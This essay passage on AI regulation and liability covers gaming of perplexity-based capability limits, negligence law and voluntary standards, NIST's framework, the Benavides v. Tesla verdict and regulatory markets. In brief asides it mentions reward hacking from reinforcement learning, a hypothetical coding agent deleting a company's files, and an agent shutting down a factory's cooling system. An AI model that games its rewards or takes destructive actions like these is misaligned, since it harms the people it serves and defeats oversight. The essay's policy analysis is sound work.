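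Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

For example, suppose the agreed limit is a perplexity of 8, and a company's model scores 5, which makes it too capable. The company makes the model spread half of its probability evenly over all 100,000 words in its vocabulary. The correct word's probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.1, and perplexity rises to about 10, so the model now complies. But the most likely word is still the same, so if the model always picks that word, it will write the same text and carry out the same actions as before. An inspector could discover this particular trick, but only with access to the model itself as well as the company's figures.

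Kaplan also warned that the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then keep its models' perplexity above the limit while its agents grew more capable, and it would rely more on the kind of training that produces reward hacking.

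## Voluntary standards in American courts and state statutes

Only California's Attorney General can sue an AI developer for the penalties in SB 53. But a person injured by an autonomous system can sue without showing that the company broke a statute or a promise. Judges often let juries consider voluntary standards in these cases, so the standards can affect who is held liable even though no one is required to follow them.

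### Negligence and the tugboats without radios

To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or firm would have, and injured her as a result. Voluntary standards mainly affect the argument about how much care was reasonable.

Defendants often reply that they did what everyone else in their industry does. *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision, shows why that may not be enough. Two tugboats were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time.

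Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He reasoned that a receiver was cheap and that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device. He wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Hand expressed a similar idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

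B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but it explains why the radios were an easy case. They cost little, and a lost barge cost a great deal.

### Evidence of fault, evidence of care, and a complete defence

Suppose a warehouse robot runs into a worker who is crouching to pick up a box, and a voluntary standard recommends testing robots with crouching people.

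If the manufacturer skipped the test, the worker can use the standard as evidence of fault. South Carolina's Court of Appeals allowed this kind of evidence in 2000, in a case about a child who broke her leg on a school climbing frame. The trial judge had kept national playground guidelines from the jury. A federal court in Florida has also called advisory guidelines "admissible as bearing on the standard of care", as Fryc notes in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum. The manufacturer can still argue that its own method was just as good. It would have less room to argue if it had broken a safety statute, because in many states the violation can establish negligence by itself.

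If the manufacturer ran the test and the robot passed, compliance is evidence of care. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, the jury may decide that the whole industry should have done more. Compliance tends to help most against punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, but Fryc cites cases in which it did not protect the company from them. One manufacturer had resisted safer designs to save money, and another knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people.

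Many product liability claims require proof that the product was defective or lacked adequate warnings, but not proof of carelessness. Most states allow industry standards as evidence even in those cases.

A legislature can go further and make compliance with a voluntary standard a defence to a claim. A company that qualifies then wins on that claim, even if a jury would have thought it careless.

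### NIST's framework and the state laws that cite it

The text that state AI laws most often name is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It groups its advice under four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for risk and write the policies they will follow.
- **Map:** describe where the system will work, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
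- **Measure:** test the system and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to reduce, which to accept and how to respond to failures.

For the warehouse robot, mapping should identify crouching workers as a hazard, and measuring should establish how often the robot fails to stop for them. But as Hadfield and Clark (2026) point out in *Regulatory Markets*, neither the framework nor the EU's AI Act establishes what level of risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

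State legislatures have given this framework and others like it very different effects, which Fryc compares:

| State law | What it does with outside standards |
|---|---|
| Texas | Makes compliance with NIST's framework, or another recognised one, part of a defence |
| Colorado, original 2024 act | Required companies using high-risk AI to run a risk programme aligned with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar text, and made compliance a defence against the state |
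| California (SB 53) | Requires large developers to publish how they use outside standards |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Requires developers to disclose how they handle outside standards |
| Montana | Requires a risk framework that considers outside standards when AI controls critical infrastructure |

The Texas act, in effect since January 1, 2026, mostly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as building AI to encourage self-harm. A company can use the act's defence only if it substantially complies with a recognised framework and discovered the violation through its own internal review. The defence applies when the state's attorney general sues under the act, so it would not stop the injured warehouse worker from suing for negligence.

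Colorado's original act gave voluntary frameworks the most weight, because it required companies to use one and rewarded them for doing so. The state's AI policy working group later proposed a revision that did not mention outside standards.

Lawmakers in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont have proposed bills that would give companies much more protection. The bills would shield a developer from product liability claims if it tested its system "consistent with industry best practices" and filed a data sheet with the attorney general. In effect, this would reverse *The T.J. Hooper* for AI. The tug owner could have met such a test in 1928 because the industry's best practice was arguably to sail without a radio. A Washington State bill would presume that a company following NIST's framework complies with the law, much as the EU does for its harmonised standards. The EU, however, grants this presumption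 only after the Commission has checked the standard against the law.

### How a court could tell whether a firm followed it

Suppose the robot's manufacturer assigned responsibility for safety, identified crouching workers as a hazard, and found in tests that the robot fails to stop for one in 10,000 of them. The company had decided in advance to accept up to one failure in 5,000, so it sold the robot. A competitor that accepts only one in 20,000 would not have sold the same robot. Both companies could truthfully say they followed NIST's framework.

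A court could check whether the policies and test records exist, whether they are dated before the accident, and whether the company kept to its own limit. But as with AI developers' own safety frameworks, judging a company by its own limit favors companies that set looser ones. A competitor with a stricter limit would look careless if it sold the same robot.

Each side would probably also hire an expert to testify about what competent firms do. NIST offers a companion "playbook" of suggested actions but doesn't intend it as a checklist, so the experts could easily disagree about how many of the suggestions a firm may skip. A judge in Texas would have the same difficulty deciding what it means to "substantially" comply.

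Negligence can be easier to determine than compliance. Suppose each robot meets a crouching worker 100 times a year and hits one about once a century. If the average injury costs $50,000, the expected harm is $500 per robot per year. An extra sensor that prevents nine in ten of these collisions would avoid $450 of that harm. If the sensor costs $200 a year, omitting it is negligent under Hand's formula, even though the company carried out all four of NIST's functions. The framework still helps the injured worker, because following it creates the test records her lawyer needs.

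### NIST's work on AI agents

NIST wrote its framework before AI agents were in wide use. *NIST's Agent Standards Are Voluntary* (Nair, 2026) reports that NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and that guidance for fields such as healthcare and finance was due in the last quarter of the year. The article seems to be by an AI writer on the news site Forkast, so its dates may be unreliable.

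Nair also claims that plaintiffs' lawyers are already treating the agent standards as binding, but names no lawsuit where they have done so. Such a lawsuit would be difficult because a standard published in 2027 would be weak evidence of what a reasonable firm should have done in 2026, though a public draft might show that the firm could have known about a danger. Until NIST finishes the standards, someone suing over a coding agent that deleted her company's files would have to rely on general frameworks, the developer's own policies and expert witnesses.

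### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

A jury can find a company liable when no specific standard exists, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The case concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls a car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Autopilot is therefore less autonomous than a driverless taxi.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

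McGee had run a stop sign with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. He settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. They argued that Tesla shared the blame because the car lacked three features and adequate warnings:

- "geofencing", which would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
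- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

No federal standard required any of these for a driver-assistance system. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that they were not industry custom in 2019 and that the car met every industry standard of the time.

This argument is close to the tug owner's and has a similar weakness. General Motors had been selling a driver-assistance system with both a driver-facing camera and geofencing since 2017. That same year, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB issued a nonbinding recommendation that Tesla and other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better. The argument is stronger for the third feature because, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out, braking for hazards outside the lane can make a car stop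 for things that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision.

The jury reached its verdict on August 1, 2025 (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025). It found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%.

| Part of the verdict | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation for the victims' losses | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share of that | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
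| Total against Tesla | about $243 million |

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

Much of the argument on appeal concerns punitive damages, which Florida caps at three times the compensatory damages. The trial judge applied the cap to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, setting a limit of $387 million. Tesla's supporters would apply it only to Tesla's share, which would lower the limit to about $128 million and cut the punitive award by $72 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) goes further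 and argues that a company should pay no punitive damages when the driver was mainly to blame.

In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida state appeals court refused to let a plaintiff seek punitive damages over an Autopilot death, partly because the system had complied with all industry and regulatory standards. Compliance has not yet protected Tesla from punitive damages in another court in Florida, in a case about the same product.

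The case shows that a company can be liable even if no regulator has set a standard. It also shows how little guidance a verdict gives other companies. A carmaker can't tell from it whether geofencing alone would have been enough, or how often a driver must look at the road. A safety standard could have answered both questions before anyone bought the car.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects that Tesla could have reduced its liability by leaving Autopilot out, since the plaintiffs did not claim that every car needs the three features. This is a fair worry about incentives, but the plaintiffs' distinction between cars with and without Autopilot makes sense. A driver who believes the car is watching the road is more likely to look for a dropped phone, so a feature that takes over part of the driving can require safeguards that an ordinary car doesn't need.

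### What lawsuits leave uncovered

The threat of such verdicts puts real pressure on companies. The punitive award alone is nearly twice the $105 million maximum federal penalty for a related series of vehicle safety violations. But the pressure works only under certain conditions.

A lawsuit comes after the harm, and in this case the verdict came more than six years after the crash. Tesla sold millions more cars in that time. NHTSA can order a recall much sooner.

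Most cases never reach a verdict. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) that Tesla settled a suit in September 2026, on confidential terms, over the death of a Model S driver whose car hit a parked fire truck in 2023. A settlement can compensate a family quickly, but other companies and regulators learn little from it about what went wrong.

The injured person also has to prove what caused the harm. The Benavides jury had an identifiable car and a driver who admitted to looking for his phone. If several companies' AI agents exchange messages and one of them shuts down a factory's cooling system, the victim may be unable to find out whose agent made the mistake, or to reproduce the events once the developers have updated their models.

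Finally, the defendant must be able to pay. Suppose a start-up's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and a safeguard that costs $1 million a year would remove the risk. The safeguard is well worth buying, because it prevents an average of $10 million in harm a year. But if the start-up has only $20 million to lose, its own expected loss is just $200,000 a year, so it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Compulsory insurance would give it a better incentive, but would require a binding rule.

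Legislatures can also remove this pressure by limiting liability. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee on March 13, 2026, according to Electrek, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### The case for standards in place of statutes

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes the most developed argument for relying on private standards instead of statutes. It compares imperfect standards with the imperfect laws that governments actually write, and argues that standards do better on four grounds.

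Standards compete, while a statute imposes one answer. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect household devices to local networks, but buyers chose Wi-Fi because it was faster and had a longer range. In the 1990s, the US government promoted its own encryption hardware, the "Clipper Chip", but a researcher found serious flaws in it and few companies adopted it.

Voluntary standards work well for Wi-Fi because the person who buys a bad router suffers from it. Safety is different when the risk falls on someone else, as when a warehouse saves money by buying a cheaper robot and a worker gets hurt. Mueller and Yoo accept that some standards impose costs on companies without an immediate benefit, and that companies might move to whichever standards body has the weakest requirements. They expect a public backlash to deter such moves, but criticism did not make Anthropic restore its promise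 to pause.

Mueller and Yoo's next argument is about expertise. Developers know how their systems fail, and agencies struggle to hire people who could earn up to $800,000 a year in industry. But the experts mostly work for the companies that will have to follow the standard. In an example from the article, civil society members make up only 15% of a standards body's participants, so the body could declare consensus even if most of them objected. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group, which would be an improvement but would slow the work down.

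They also argue that standards adapt faster. The EU spent more than a year drafting its AI Act assuming that each system would have one purpose, then had to rework the draft after ChatGPT appeared. This is a good criticism of detailed statutes, but the private bodies writing standards for the Act were also late. Although standards bodies avoid some of the procedures that delay legislators, a careful process with many participants is still slow.

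The last argument for voluntary standards is that a company can follow one international standard in many countries, while a statute applies only in the jurisdiction that passed it. This is probably the strongest argument. The United Nations driving regulation shows that governments can achieve something similar, though it took them years.

The larger difficulty is that Mueller and Yoo's proposal depends on law. They rely on the threat of new regulation and on negligence and product liability claims to explain why companies would voluntarily follow demanding standards. They also want the government to punish firms that falsely claim to follow a standard. A threat of regulation is credible only if legislators are sometimes willing to regulate, and lawsuits have the gaps described above. Mueller and Yoo have a good argument for letting standards bodies write most of the technical detail, but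 a weaker one for doing without binding rules.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark agree that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI in detail, but they don't think private standards bodies should decide how much risk or discrimination the public must accept. They propose "regulatory markets", in which elected governments choose the goals and private companies compete to achieve them. Clark works at Anthropic, a company this system would regulate.

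For driverless cars, it could work like this:

1. The government sets a required result, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve the result.
3. Every driverless car company must hire one of them, and can switch to another.
4. The private regulator writes rules, inspects the cars' data and looks for dangerous behaviour. It might even be able to change the cars' software.
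5. The government audits the results and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator whose clients crash too often.

Unlike NIST's framework, this system is mandatory for companies, and a public authority sets the pass mark. The system also gives engineers a commercial reason to invent better safety tests, which neither a standards committee nor a government agency does very well. The government would have to oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

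The weak point is that companies choose their own regulators. Private regulators are supposed to compete on price and efficiency, with the licence guaranteeing their quality. But if the government can't tell a strict regulator from a lenient one, companies have a strong incentive to hire the lenient one.

Telling good regulators from bad ones could take a long time. Suppose the limit is nine deaths or serious injuries per 100 million miles, about the average on British roads, and one regulator's clients drive 20 million miles a year. The limit allows them an average of 1.8 casualties a year. Since even a good regulator can have an unlucky year, the government might act only when there are five or more. A regulator whose clients were exactly at the limit would reach five in about 4% of years. One whose clients were at twice the limit would reach five in only about 29% of years, so it could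 easily keep its licence for several years.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge these dangers, citing the credit rating agencies, which faced no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing's 737 MAX, whose crashes followed years of underfunded oversight by the aviation regulator. They also warn that competition between regulators may fail where only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, because there would be too few customers to support several regulators.

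The government could detect a lenient regulator sooner by examining near misses and rerunning some of the regulator's tests. It would then need many of the engineers the system was meant to make unnecessary, and Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still have to recruit some of its own.
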